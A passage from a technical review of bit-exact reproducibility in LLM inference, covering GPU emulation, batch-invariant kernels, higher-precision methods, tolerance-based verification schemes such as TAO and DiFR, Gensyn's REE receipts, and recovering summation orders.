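- Adding requests to the batch usually changed the first request's bits, but the content of the added requests never did.

Changing the batch size did not always change the resulting bits. In prefill, it had no effect for prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, probably because the library used the same kernel for all large matrices. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same bits, though less often as the context grew.

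GPUs gave different results unless they were closely related. The two versions of the A100 mentioned earlier matched each other, and two versions of the H100 matched each other and the H200. The A100, A40 and L40S all gave different results, which Cankaya attributes to differences in chip architecture. But Khattak and Mikaitis found the same 16-bit matrix arithmetic in all three, so the matrix units can't be the cause. More likely, NVIDIA's library chose different kernels for the three chips, or their special function units returned different values.

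An auditor with the wrong GPU and no emulator can detect only large changes. Cankaya compared the effect of various settings with the difference between an A100 and an H100. Two kinds of 4-bit compression differed by 21 to 27 times that amount, and different attention methods by 5 to 10 times. Changing the batch size or splitting a layer over more chips made no more difference than changing the GPU, so the auditor would miss either change.

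### Emulating whole layers of Qwen3-4B

Cankaya's emulator runs entirely on ordinary processors and imitates the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. It takes its matrix-unit rules from Khattak and Mikaitis and from MMA-Sim, and combines them with the tables for special functions and the hidden compiler rewrites described earlier.

The emulator also has to follow each kernel's order of summation. For kernels built with NVIDIA's open CUTLASS library, Cankaya could read the order from the code. The cuBLAS library is closed, and Cankaya could find no pattern in how it chooses kernels, but it can report which kernel it would use for a given matrix shape. Cankaya queried it for every shape the model needs, once for each type of GPU, and stored the results in a catalogue. The kernels in the catalogue used only four orders of summation.

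Most matrix products start from a running total of zero, but in attention, FlashAttention-2 adds the result for each new block of tokens to the output of the previous blocks. The emulator has to carry this output into the next sum exactly, because it affects the position of the window in that sum.

Cankaya compared intermediate values as well as final outputs. In the feed-forward part of a layer, which consists mainly of three large matrix products, the emulator matched all four GPUs in every element. In the attention part, it matched all 71 million elements at a length of 4,000 tokens. It also matched the A100 on a pass through the whole 36-layer model.

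The choice of library matters as much as the choice of chip. On the L40, with 256 tokens, CUTLASS and cuBLAS gave different values for 71% of the outputs of one matrix product. An emulator that modelled the matrix unit perfectly but used the wrong kernel would have reported a mismatch there.

The method has several limits so far:

- **Closed kernels.** For short inputs, cuBLAS on the H100 sometimes uses a proprietary family of kernels called nvjet. With 100 tokens, 37.9% of the outputs of one matrix product were wrong. From 250 tokens upwards, there were no differences.
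- **Dense models only.** The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts layers. Cankaya read the code of one such layer and found no new kinds of arithmetic in it.
- **NVIDIA only.** Models of AMD's matrix units exist, but nobody has combined them with AMD's kernels and special functions in the same way.
- **Inference only.** Training needs further kernels to compute gradients, and some of these use atomic additions unless the developers choose deterministic versions.

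### What the provider has to record

Cankaya lists five items that an auditor needs in order to recompute an output exactly:

1. the exact type of GPU;
2. the model's weights, in the format that the server uses;
3. how the model is divided over several chips, separately for prefill and decode;
4. the versions of all software, and any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at every pass through the model.

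The first four rarely change while a server is running. The batch size can change at every step, but it is a single whole number, so recording it adds almost no overhead. If the server mixes prefill and decode in one pass, the record must also include which requests were at which stage and how long they were. Random sampling of tokens needs a separate record.

Some servers would need to record more. A server that uses prefix caching would have to record the history of the cache or recompute the prefix. If software tunes or compiles its kernels at run time, version numbers may not identify them, so it would be safer to record the kernels and settings that ran.

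### Recording conditions or imposing a form

Recording lets the provider's server run at full speed on its usual software. Imposing a form usually slows the server down, especially if it has to give up the matrix units. The slowdown from batch invariance alone may become small. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels in its V4 models.

The auditor must do the extra computation instead. Cankaya considers a daily check of 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three large server processors, and Cankaya estimates that emulation would need at least ten times as many. That estimate looks optimistic, because at Hawkeye's speed the same check would need more than 16,000 M4 Pro processors. A server processor has many more cores, and better code would help,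 but the gap is wide enough that the amount of hardware needed remains an open question. An auditor who owns a few GPUs of the right type could avoid emulation altogether.

Emulators also need maintenance, because each new chip needs new tests and a new library version can change the kernels. A mistake in the emulator could make an honest provider look like a cheat. This is a real danger because earlier models of matrix units often turned out to be wrong. With a canonical form, the provider and the auditor can both read the rule in advance, and the provider can test its software against it. The auditor can use any conforming machine without knowing what hardware the provider used.

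Cankaya's strongest argument for recording is that output bits can expose undeclared work. Suppose a data centre reports batches of 20 requests but secretly adds five more. With ordinary kernels, the outputs carry the rounding errors of a batch of 25, and a re-run with 20 will usually give different bits. Batch-invariant kernels give the same bits for either batch size, so the re-run would not detect the extra requests. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the inspectors want to check.

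Batch size does not always affect the output bits, which weakens this argument. Where batches of 4 and 5 give the same bits, an operator can hide a fifth request, and in prefill with long prompts, Cankaya's own results show no trace of the batch size. Inspectors who rely on ordinary kernels can detect only those changes in batch size that happen to alter the bits in the vendor's library.

A canonical form could also deliberately make the result depend on the batch size. It could prescribe an order of summation that changes with every additional request, for example by moving the point where the kernel splits each sum. A false report of the batch size would then change the bits much more reliably than it does with today's kernels. The provider would still have to record the batch size and would lose the convenience of batch invariance, so this option is attractive mainly for inspections and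 much less so for reinforcement learning or software testing.

The two approaches can also work together. A provider could run batch-invariant kernels on the matrix units and publish their order of summation, while the auditor emulates only the chip. The auditor would then not need the batch sizes or a catalogue of closed kernels, and the provider would keep most of the speed of its matrix units.

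## Higher precision and tolerances as alternatives to exact agreement

Canonical forms and emulators aim to produce identical bits, but many users care only about the text or the final answer. For them, computing with more digits may be enough, because rounding then rarely changes a token. Similarly, auditors can accept any result within a set tolerance of their own.

### Storing 16 bits and computing in 32

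LayerCast, which Cooper and colleagues compared with ReproFuse, takes the first approach. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, developed it after running four language models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations. The configurations varied the GPU type (A100 or L40S), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests).

Long answers made the differences worse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, varied most. In bfloat16, its accuracy on the AIME24 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,200 tokens. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.04 points. In float32, the standard deviation fell to 0 on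 AIME24 and 0.12 points on MATH500.

Yuan and colleagues show how close some token choices were. In one run, the model gave the next token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%.

LayerCast computes in float32 but keeps each weight matrix in bfloat16 until it is needed, which uses 34% less memory than full float32. The same model produced different texts across the configurations for more than 90% of MATH500 problems in bfloat16, 2.2% in float32 and less than 3.4% with LayerCast.

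### How often does a token flip?

A few texts still differ with LayerCast because the order of summation varies between machines. Cooper and colleagues worked out how often this should happen by measuring, at each token, the decision margin (the top token's lead) and the shift Δ (the difference between the margins on two GPUs). They measured both in nats, which are units of natural logarithm. A token that leads by 1 nat is about 2.7 times as probable as its rival.

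A shift of 0.06 nats can flip a token that leads by 0.05 but not one that leads by 0.1.

The models were usually confident. Over 2.6 million tokens, the median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. But about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1 nats, and about 1 in 10,000 had one below 0.001. In this range, the share of tokens with a margin below x is close to ρ·x, where the density ρ lies between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat. For a shift of size |Δ|, the probability p that a token flips, and the probability that a text of L tokens contains at least one flip, are then roughly

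p = ½ · ρ · |Δ|

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

The factor of one half is there because a shift is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it.

In bfloat16, the median shift between GPUs was 0.063 nats. With a density of 0.1 per nat, p is ½ · 0.1 · 0.063 = 0.00315, or about 0.3% per token. The chance of at least one flip over 1,000 tokens is then 96%. The table repeats the calculation for the smaller shifts that Cooper and colleagues measured with LayerCast and ReproFuse.

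| Method and GPUs | Median shift (nats) | Flips per million tokens | Chance of a flip in 1,000 tokens | Chance of a flip in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.063 | 3,150 | 96% | nearly 100% |
| LayerCast, A100 and L40S | 0.000018 | 0.9 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| ReproFuse, H100 and either of the others | 0.0000079 | 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.4% |

These figures use one typical shift for every token. Cooper and colleagues used the full range of measured shifts and treated shifts and margins as independent. Across the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method in which texts had diverged, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5, which is close for such a simple calculation. The margins at the first differing token also fit the explanation: their median was 0.125 nats in bfloat16 and between 0.000011 and 0.000074 with LayerCast.

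The share of positions with a margin below a small threshold is proportional to that threshold, so a shift ten times smaller makes flips ten times rarer. Flips remain possible at any level of precision because only a shift of exactly zero rules them out, and with LayerCast the margins on an A100 and an L40S were bitwise equal at only 4.0% of positions. Two servers, one with each GPU, that each generated the same million tokens a day with LayerCast would produce different tokens about once a day.

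### HEAL: keeping more digits on the matrix units

Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* that bitwise agreement is stricter than necessary. They say that users in medicine, law or finance need the same conclusion on every machine, and that numerical errors do no harm if they are too small to change that conclusion.

They first looked for the source of the errors by examining the machine instructions of common kernels. Most of these kernels already add in float32, even when the model runs in bfloat16. Most of the error arises when a kernel rounds its result to 16 bits to store it. This rounding can also turn a tiny difference between two machines into a full bfloat16 step, as happened in the LoRA runs described earlier.

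Their method, HEAL, keeps more digits at these points but still uses the matrix units. The numbers passed between layers stay in float32. Before a matrix product, HEAL splits each activation into two FP16 numbers, one for the leading digits and one for the rest. With three-digit decimals, it would split 1.23456 into 1.23 and 4.56/1,000. The matrix unit multiplies both parts by the weights, and the kernel adds the two results.

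Attention needs a different solution because storing the keys and values in float32 would double the size of the KV cache. HEAL stores them as 16-bit integers with shared scales. FP16 uses five of its 16 bits for each number's exponent, and a shared scale frees those bits to store more significant digits.

Zhu and colleagues tested five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, using an A100, an H100 and AMD's MI300X. They counted how often the final answer differed from that of a float32 run on the H100. The table shows the range of this frequency across the five models, averaged over the GPUs, and the time per token for Qwen3-14B.

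| Method | Different answers | A100 (ms) | H100 (ms) | MI300X (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8.03–16.53% | 108 | 42 | 55 |
| LayerCast with TF32 | 1.97–3.77% | 259 | 115 | 128 |
| LayerCast with float32 | 0–0.01% | 1,332 | 547 | 243 |
| HEAL without split activations in the large matrix products | 0.66–1.25% | 130 | 54 | 78 |
| HEAL | 0.06–0.10% | 236 | 92 | 117 |

HEAL takes a little more than twice as long as bfloat16, while float32 takes 4 to 13 times as long. A provider that can tolerate about 1% of its answers changing could use the faster version of HEAL, which takes 20% to 41% longer than bfloat16.

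HEAL's own results cast doubt on the claim that errors become harmless below some threshold. They fit better with Cooper and colleagues' analysis, which predicts that changed answers become steadily rarer as errors shrink. For Qwen3-14B, the typical last-layer error was about 45 times smaller with HEAL than with FP16, and changed answers were about 55 times rarer, but roughly 3 of the 4,500 questions still got a different answer. Zhu and colleagues found that many of the changed answers at high precision came from questions on which the model was uncertain between options, and they suggest measuring reproducibility on questions where it is confident. That would lower the measured rate of changed answers, but a hospital or a court can't restrict itself to such questions.

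### One GPU, two 16-bit formats

Changing the number format can change the text a model generates, even on the same hardware. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in bfloat16 and FP16 on one GPU. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical text, but 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark, gave different text in the two formats. With TinyLlama-1.1B, the texts differed for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, the two highest logits in bfloat16 were exactly tied at the first token where the texts differed.

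Du and colleagues tried recomputing the last matrix product, which produces the logits, in float32 whenever the margin fell below 0.001. This happened at 0.7% to 1.4% of tokens and added less than 4% to the running time. The share of identical texts rose from 41% to 63%. Recomputing at every token raised it only to 60%, because it also changed decisions on which the two formats had already agreed.

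The repair can't correct errors from earlier layers. Of the 59 problems whose outputs differed, 29 had a margin above 0.001 at the first differing token, so the repair wasn't triggered there. It fixed 22 of the other 30. In further tests, it didn't help with batches of eight or more requests, and it helped very little when every layer used FP8.

Computing everything in float32 raised agreement only to 88%, because the two copies of the model had slightly different weights. One copy's weights had been stored in bfloat16 and the other's in FP16, and more precise arithmetic can't recover the digits lost in that rounding.

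### Rounding differences away and logging the exceptions

Extra precision can also produce identical bits if both parties round the extra digits away. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses this method to check model training. The trainer and the auditor compute each layer in float64 and round the result to float32. Their GPUs usually disagree only in the last digits of the float64 result, which the rounding removes.

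The method fails when a value lies near the midpoint between two float32 numbers. Suppose both parties round to three digits, and the trainer gets 2.34501 while the auditor gets 2.34499. The trainer rounds to 2.35 and the auditor to 2.34. To prevent this, the trainer logs "up" for this value, and the auditor then rounds up too.

The auditor must not copy every rounding direction. If the trainer gets 2.340001 and the auditor gets 2.339999, both round to 2.34, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. If the auditor copied "down", it would get 2.33. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" when a value is very close to its rounded result. The threshold for "very close" has to suit the largest difference that two GPUs can produce, which the researchers estimated experimentally for each type of layer.

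They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 and fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA GPU. For every pair of GPUs, the trainer and the auditor got identical weights. In their unoptimised prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The log is large because it has an entry for every number that a layer produces. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries have 243 combinations and fit into one byte. Even so, the compressed log took 96 MB per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. The auditor used only 20 to 25 entries per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones. When both parties kept five fewer bits, the auditor needed no corrections in the tests. As with decision margins, coarser rounding makes boundary cases rarer but doesn't exclude them.

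The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the final model. When a value is near a midpoint, the auditor would accept rounding in either direction, so the trainer could choose the direction that leads to a model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues consider the danger small because few values are near a midpoint and the trainer must still use the agreed data and settings.

Logged rounding fits poorly with the scheme of Arun and colleagues, which relies on honest providers returning identical results, because the correct result depends on the GPU that produced the log. Two honest trainers with different GPUs could produce two different models, each consistent with its own log, and a referee would have no reason to prefer either. Providers using RepOps don't need a log.

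### Limits for each operation

An auditor who accepts small differences needs neither special kernels nor a log, but has to decide how large a difference to allow. *TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) sets separate limits for each operation in the model's graph. If a challenger's recomputation differs from the provider's result by more than these limits, the two parties narrow the dispute to a single operation.

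TAO has two kinds of limit. The first comes from the theory of rounding errors. When a program adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about

n · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 0.00000006 in float32. This covers the unlikely case in which every rounding error has the same sign. If the errors partly cancel, as they usually do, 4√n can replace n with a very small chance of being wrong. For 4,096 numbers, this makes the limit 16 times tighter.

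The second kind of limit comes from measurements. Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU with 50 inputs and compared the results of every operation between every pair of GPUs. They recorded the distribution of the differences, including the median, the 95th percentile and the maximum. They set the limit for each percentile at three times the largest value they observed. For language models, the measured errors were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

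With the measured limits, the system raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. That result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. A new type of GPU could produce larger differences than the four types in the calibration, so its owner would need new measurements before using it with the system.

To test whether a dishonest provider could alter outputs without being detected, the researchers also searched for small changes to intermediate results that would make the model choose a different token or label without exceeding any limit. Under the measured limits, none of the 1,250 attempts per model succeeded. Under the tighter theoretical limit, up to 2.4% succeeded for Qwen3-8B, depending on the group of targets. Under the strict worst-case limit, up to 12.6% succeeded for Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% for the older model BERT-large.

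The perfect score for the measured limits doesn't show that every token is safe. Yao and colleagues picked the target tokens at random from groups sorted by margin, and even in the easiest group for Qwen3-8B, the targets started about 18 logits below the top token. Real texts contain many near-ties, where a much smaller change is enough to switch the token. The experiment therefore shows only that a provider can't make the model produce an arbitrary token.

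TAO adds little to the running time. For Qwen3-8B, Yao and colleagues measured 0.3% more latency with TAO's determinism settings than without them. However, they ran the models in float32, so the figure excludes the latency added by giving up 16-bit arithmetic. Disputes can be harder to settle than when results must match bit for bit. If a result lies within the theoretical limit but outside the measured one, a committee has to recompute the operation and vote, and the verdict is reliable only if most members are honest.

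### DiFR: checking the tokens

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit for a large sample of tokens instead of for each operation. Its main method, Token-DiFR, needs only the text and the provider's random seed.

The provider's software must sample each token by drawing a random number for every token in the vocabulary, scaling it by the temperature (a setting that controls how random the text is) and adding it to that token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. Most serving software already samples this way. A verifier with the same seed draws the same random numbers, so only a numerical difference in the logits can lead to a different choice.

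Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 5.3 for token B and 5.2 for token A, and the provider reported A. The token's score is then 5.3 − 5.2 = 0.1, small enough to be a rounding difference. If the provider had reported B, the score would be 0. The verifier can process the whole text in one prefill pass, which takes less compute than generating it again. It caps very large scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

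To set the threshold, the verifier collects scores from honest runs on every combination of hardware and software it considers acceptable. It then flags a provider whose average falls outside their range. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, a sample from a 4-bit model scored higher than an honest one more than 99.9% of the time (an AUC above 0.999). For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect an FP8 cache, a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

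Accepting more kinds of hardware weakens the test. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the honest runs came from both A100 and H200 GPUs. Differences between the two widened the acceptable range, which made the change in temperature hard to detect. When the provider and the verifier both used H200s, the test worked about as well as for Llama.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, detects 4-bit models from two tokens. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations, and the verifier compares it with its own. A matching record shows that the model processed the text, but the provider could have produced the text by other means and then run the model on it, so the verifier must also check the sampling.

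A tolerance wide enough to accept the differences between honest machines also lets a dishonest provider deviate by the same amount. When two tokens are nearly tied, the provider can choose either, and could use those choices to encode the hidden messages that Cankaya warns about. A test based on averages can also miss a change that affects only a few requests. Tighter limits reduce this freedom but lead to more false accusations against honest providers, unless everyone uses similar hardware and software.

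### Same answer, same tokens or same bits

The same final answer is enough for someone who only uses the result. Du and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to write programs in both 16-bit formats. The programs' test results agreed for 97.6% of the tasks, although only 26.2% of the texts were identical. On school mathematics, however, 19% of the same model's answers changed between right and wrong, while its accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other. Such changes are acceptable to a researcher who reports an average, but not to a patient whose diagnosis depends on one answer. For benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several random samples and reporting error bars, or using float32 if there is only one greedy run.

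Comparing whole texts in software tests requires the same tokens, as does replaying an agent's actions to find a fault. Higher precision is often enough for both. By the calculation above, 1,000 tests of 1,000 tokens each would produce about one false mismatch between an A100 and an L40S with LayerCast, which a developer can investigate by hand.

Parties who compare hashes need identical bits, because a hash doesn't show how large a difference is. Requiring identical bits is also safer when a mismatch leads to a penalty, or when inspectors fear that an operator will use a tolerance to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues agree that a verifier can simply test for equality if the provider runs batch-invariant kernels on known hardware. But they expect statistical checks to remain necessary for comparing providers that use different GPUs and their own kernels.

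## Writing the canonical form down and testing implementations against it

Parties who compare hashes need a description of the canonical form complete enough for a stranger to implement. For a language model, the description has at least eight parts.

| Part | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the stored bytes, in the format the machine uses |
| Graph | Every basic operation and its inputs, with each format conversion listed as an operation |
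| Number formats | The format of every input, product, running total and output, with rules for rounding, overflow, subnormals and NaN |
| Elementary functions | Correct rounding, or one algorithm with all its constants |
| Reduction trees | The order of every sum, worked out from the shape of the matrices and not from the chip |
| Ties | Which token or expert wins when scores are equal |
| Sampler | The random-number generator, its key and counter, and the procedure that turns a random number into a token |
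| Input encoding | The version of the tokenizer, the chat template and everything the template inserts |

Exchange formats such as ONNX and StableHLO cover the graph but not the order of summation.

The weights' hash has to cover the converted file, because even converting weights to a smaller format can give different results on different machines. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) used llama.cpp to compress a 1.5-billion-parameter model on x86-64 and on ARM. With default compiler settings, three of the four compressed formats had different bytes on the two architectures. Turning off the automatic contraction of multiplications and additions into FMAs made all four match.

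### A sample specification for one linear layer

A linear layer multiplies a token's activations by a weight matrix. The specification below covers a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

```
Weights    W[i,k], i and k from 0 to 4095, bfloat16, stored row by
           row, low byte first; SHA-256 hash: (64 hexadecimal digits)
Input      x[k], k from 0 to 4095, bfloat16, for one token
Convert    W and x to float32 (exact)
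Sum        for each output i:
               for s = 0, 1, 2, 3:
                   t[s] = +0
                   for k = 1024*s to 1024*s + 1023, in ascending order:
                       t[s] = fma(W[i,k], x[k], t[s])
               total = (t[0] + t[1]) + (t[2] + t[3])
Output     y[i] = total, converted to bfloat16
Rounding   to nearest, ties to even; overflow gives infinity
Special    keep subnormals; replace any NaN in y with 0x7FC0
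```

Four thread blocks can share each sum, because the segments are independent until the last step. Implementers may choose the order of the outputs, the shape of the tiles and the number of threads. The rule doesn't depend on other tokens, so the layer is batch-invariant. A version for layers of any size would need a rule for the number of segments, such as one per 1,024 products, and another for the remainder.

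A specification should also include test cases with known answers. Suppose all products are zero except 2²⁴ at k = 0, 1 at each of k = 1, k = 1,024 and k = 1,025, and −2²⁴ at k = 2,048. The four segments sum to 2²⁴, 2, −2²⁴ and 0, because rounding removes the 1 in the first segment, so the layer must return 2. A kernel that adds all 4,096 products in one sequence loses every 1 to rounding and returns 0. A kernel that returns the exact sum, 3, also fails the test.

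Yang and colleagues describe matrix products more compactly, listing only the parameters that affect the bits of the result. The list includes the matrix instruction, so it can specify results for one family of chips but not for all chips.

### Written standards and reference programs

A written standard defines the results in words and formulas, and a slow reference program computes them. Implementers can choose the hardware, the programming language and the way they divide the work. The integer engine in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* has a plain reference program without parallel steps. Its faster versions returned the same hash with and without vector instructions, on one thread and on sixteen.

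A standard goes out of date slowly because it doesn't depend on any particular chip or library. Its main risk is that the text and the program differ, as they did for MMA-Sim's model of the MI300X, so the standard should specify which takes precedence.

*Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes governing machine-learning kernels through a binding document, a conformance-testing body and accredited certification, as in industrial cybersecurity. But its rule on summation order allows an error that grows with the number of terms, so a certified kernel wouldn't necessarily return the canonical bits.

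Even the reference program can be ambiguous, because the C++ standard leaves the accuracy of floating-point operations to each compiler. *Reproducible floating-point results*, proposal P3375 to the C++ committee, gives a short program that calculates a distance. The result was 0.0999997 with NVIDIA's compiler, 0.0999999 with Clang, and 0.1 with Clang set to target Intel's Skylake processors.

P3375 would add correctly rounded functions for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root. If a programmer wrote each step as a call to one of these functions, the compiler could no longer merge a multiplication with an addition. The proposal does not cover exponentials, other elementary functions or parallel programs. Programmers would still be responsible for compiler settings that affect the results.

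Under the latest revision, R3, dated 12 May 2025, the committee's study group on numerics would choose an approach and forward the proposal to the group responsible for the library. No later vote appears to be on record, so the functions are still only a proposal. Earlier revisions suggested new number types, which would have required more changes to the language or its library.

### GeulPU's contract for kernels

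A numerical contract defines the rounding steps of each operation at the level at which developers write kernels, and they then check every kernel against it. GeulPU, an inference engine for home computers, has a contract of this kind. Its developer, wwoosshh (2026), in *[프로젝트 공유] GeulPU*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, lists the main rules:

- Weights keep the integers and scales of the original GGUF file, the format that llama.cpp uses. Activations are integers in blocks of 32, with a power of two as the scale of each block.
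- Sums within a block are exact integers, so their order is free. A chain of FMAs then combines the blocks in ascending order.
- Every float32 operation carries an explicit rounding instruction, and approximate instructions are forbidden.
- The exponential is a fixed polynomial, and RMSNorm adds its squares in a fixed tree.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and the step.

The rule about explicit rounding came from a test. Without the rule, NVIDIA's driver merged multiplications with additions, and 245,734 of 1,048,576 values differed from the CPU reference. With all the rules in place, the GPU and the reference agree in every bit.

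The contract slows inference only slightly when the context is short. The engine was timed in its fast mode, which stores activations with fewer digits than its exact mode. On an RTX 4070 Ti with a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, generation took 0.97 to 1.06 times as long as with llama.cpp. Adding 1,024 tokens to a context of 32,000 took 1.51 times as long with the default settings.

A contract of this kind doesn't constrain tiling or batching. Developers have to write and test new kernels for each new chip, but the contract can stay the same. GeulPU's contract comes with a reference program, so it could also be the basis of a written standard.

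Many documents researchers call contracts specify less than this. The "precision plan" in *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) specifies number formats and rounding but leaves the order of summation and the use of FMA open, so it can't support bit-exact tests. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes contracts for kernels written by AI agents. An analyser rejects any kernel in which the number of split-K segments depends on the batch size, and a second program tests the running kernel for dependencies the analyser can't trace. These checks help secure batch invariance but don't specify which bits a kernel must produce.

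The definition in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of fairness audits, includes the order of accumulation. But the researchers couldn't determine that order for any of their GPU runs, so they recorded settings and software versions instead.

### Pinned containers

A container packages a program with its libraries. Pinning it means always using the same package, identified by its hash. This takes the least work, since nobody has to describe the arithmetic. But the container doesn't include the chip or its driver, so with ordinary kernels the results may match only on the same type of GPU. Even on the same type, a driver update can change the results. Yang and colleagues note that if a program comes without machine code for a chip, the driver generates that code when the program starts.

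Containers are the least durable of the three, because a new GPU may need newer libraries, and a container with those libraries may return different bits. An outsider also can't easily write an independent implementation from a container's compiled programs.

### Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment

Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE) combines a container with canonical kernels. Gensyn offers three modes:

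- "default" uses PyTorch's standard kernels and guarantees nothing;
- "deterministic" uses PyTorch's deterministic kernels, which repeat their results on the same hardware;
- "reproducible" uses the RepOps kernels, which Gensyn says return the same bits on all supported hardware.

REE runs in reproducible mode by default. It works on NVIDIA GPUs, on Apple's chips and on CPUs alone. According to Gensyn, it supports models with up to 72 billion parameters and can split a large model's layers across several GPUs. An experimental mode for quantised models, however, works only on the H100, so nobody can check its results on another type of chip. Version 0.8.0 also changed the default number format on Apple's chips from FP16 to bfloat16, and anyone who repeats a run elsewhere must use the original run's format.

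Each run produces a receipt, a small file that contains

- the name and exact revision of the model, and a hash of its configuration;
- the prompt, the sampling settings and any tool definitions, each with a hash;
- the generated text, a hash of its tokens, their number and the reason why generation stopped;
- the device and the version of REE.

A final hash covers the model revision and the hashes of the configuration, prompt, settings, tools and output tokens.

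Users can check a receipt in two ways. The "validate" command recalculates hashes from the receipt's contents without running the model. This reveals damage and careless edits, but it misses forgeries with recalculated hashes unless the original hash is already public. The "verify" command runs the model again and compares the output. Gensyn's *Introducing REE* explains that even a successful re-run doesn't show that the prompt was truthful or the model correct.

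The receipt includes a hash of the tokens but not of the logits, which can differ even when the tokens match. The final hash also omits the REE version, which a verifier needs to know.

Three recent releases show why. Version 0.6.0 changed the output bits of an RMSNorm kernel. Version 0.7.0 updated the Transformers library, which now splits prompts into different tokens for some models, including OLMo-1B and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat. Gensyn warns that with version 0.8.0, an older receipt may pass "validate" but fail "verify", and recommends checking each receipt with the version that produced it.

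That advice works only while the old versions remain available. Gensyn publishes REE's scripts as open source, but REE also downloads proprietary components from the company's servers. Auditors who expect to check a receipt years later should keep a copy of the container, which is about 7 GB compressed.

### Probes, elements and hashes

To test whether two implementations agree, developers can start with probes, which are artificial inputs generated from a fixed seed. A program should generate the probes once and send the same bytes to every device, since the devices' random-number generators may differ. Each device then runs a single operation on them, and the developers compare every element of the output across devices. Cooper and colleagues tested ReproFuse's matrix products this way.

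Hashes are more convenient when there are many devices, because each device sends only a few bytes. But a hash doesn't show which element differs. After a mismatch, the tester can compare intermediate results to find the first operation that turned equal inputs into different outputs. The devices should hash the raw bytes rather than printed decimals, because systems can print numbers differently, which P3375 lists among the obstacles to reproducibility.

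Probes made of small whole numbers can't reveal a wrong order of addition, because every order gives the exact total. Useful probes mix positive and negative numbers of very different sizes. They should also include subnormals, exact ties, several batch sizes and sums that don't divide evenly into segments.

The rarer a difference is, the more random values a test needs to reveal it. The merged operations in GeulPU changed 23% of values, so ten random values would have had a 93% chance of revealing them. A fault that affects one value in a million would escape a test of 1,048,576 random values about a third of the time.

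If an output differs, the tester also has to rule out a mistake in the experiment. Chen turns the comparison of INT8 kernels described earlier into a seven-check procedure and lists the most likely cause of each failure. The stored files must also show that both kernels received the same numbers and that only the intended setting changed.

### Recovering an unknown summation tree

A developer may want to adopt an existing library's order of addition as the canonical one, but libraries rarely document it. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents FPRev, a tool that recovers the order without access to the code.

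FPRev sets one input to a huge number M, such as 2¹²⁷ in float32, another to −M, and all the others to 1. Adding a 1 to M or −M has no effect because the result is rounded back to M or −M. When M and −M are added together, they cancel, and every 1 added afterwards increases the sum. The output is therefore the number of terms outside the smallest subtree that contains both M and −M. Subtracting the output from n, the total number of terms, gives the number of terms in that subtree.

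For four terms a, b, c and d, there are six places to put the pair:

| M and −M at | Output of ((a + b) + c) + d | Subtree size | Output of (a + b) + (c + d) | Subtree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a, c | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| a, d | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| b, c | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| b, d | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| c, d | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

For example, with M at a, −M at c and 1 elsewhere, sequential summation gives M + 1 = M, then M − M = 0, then 0 + 1 = 1. Pairwise summation gives (M + 1) + (−M + 1) = M − M = 0.

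The sizes determine the tree. In the sequential column, a and b form a subtree of two, c joins to make three, and d joins to make four. In the pairwise column, a and b form one subtree of two, c and d form another, and the two join at the root.

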